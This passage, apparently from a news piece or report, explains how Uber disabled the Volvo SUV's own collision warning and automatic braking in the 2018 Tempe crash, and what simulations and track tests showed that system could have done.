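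Software can back up an operator who misses something. Volvo had built the car in Tempe with its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but Uber's design switched them off whenever its driving system was in control, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. In 20 simulated versions of the crash, Volvo's system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided the woman in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are optimistic. But in a separate test on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard model of the car also stopped in time or slowed considerably. Uber and Volvo later solved the interference problem, and Uber left the system on when it resumed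 testing.
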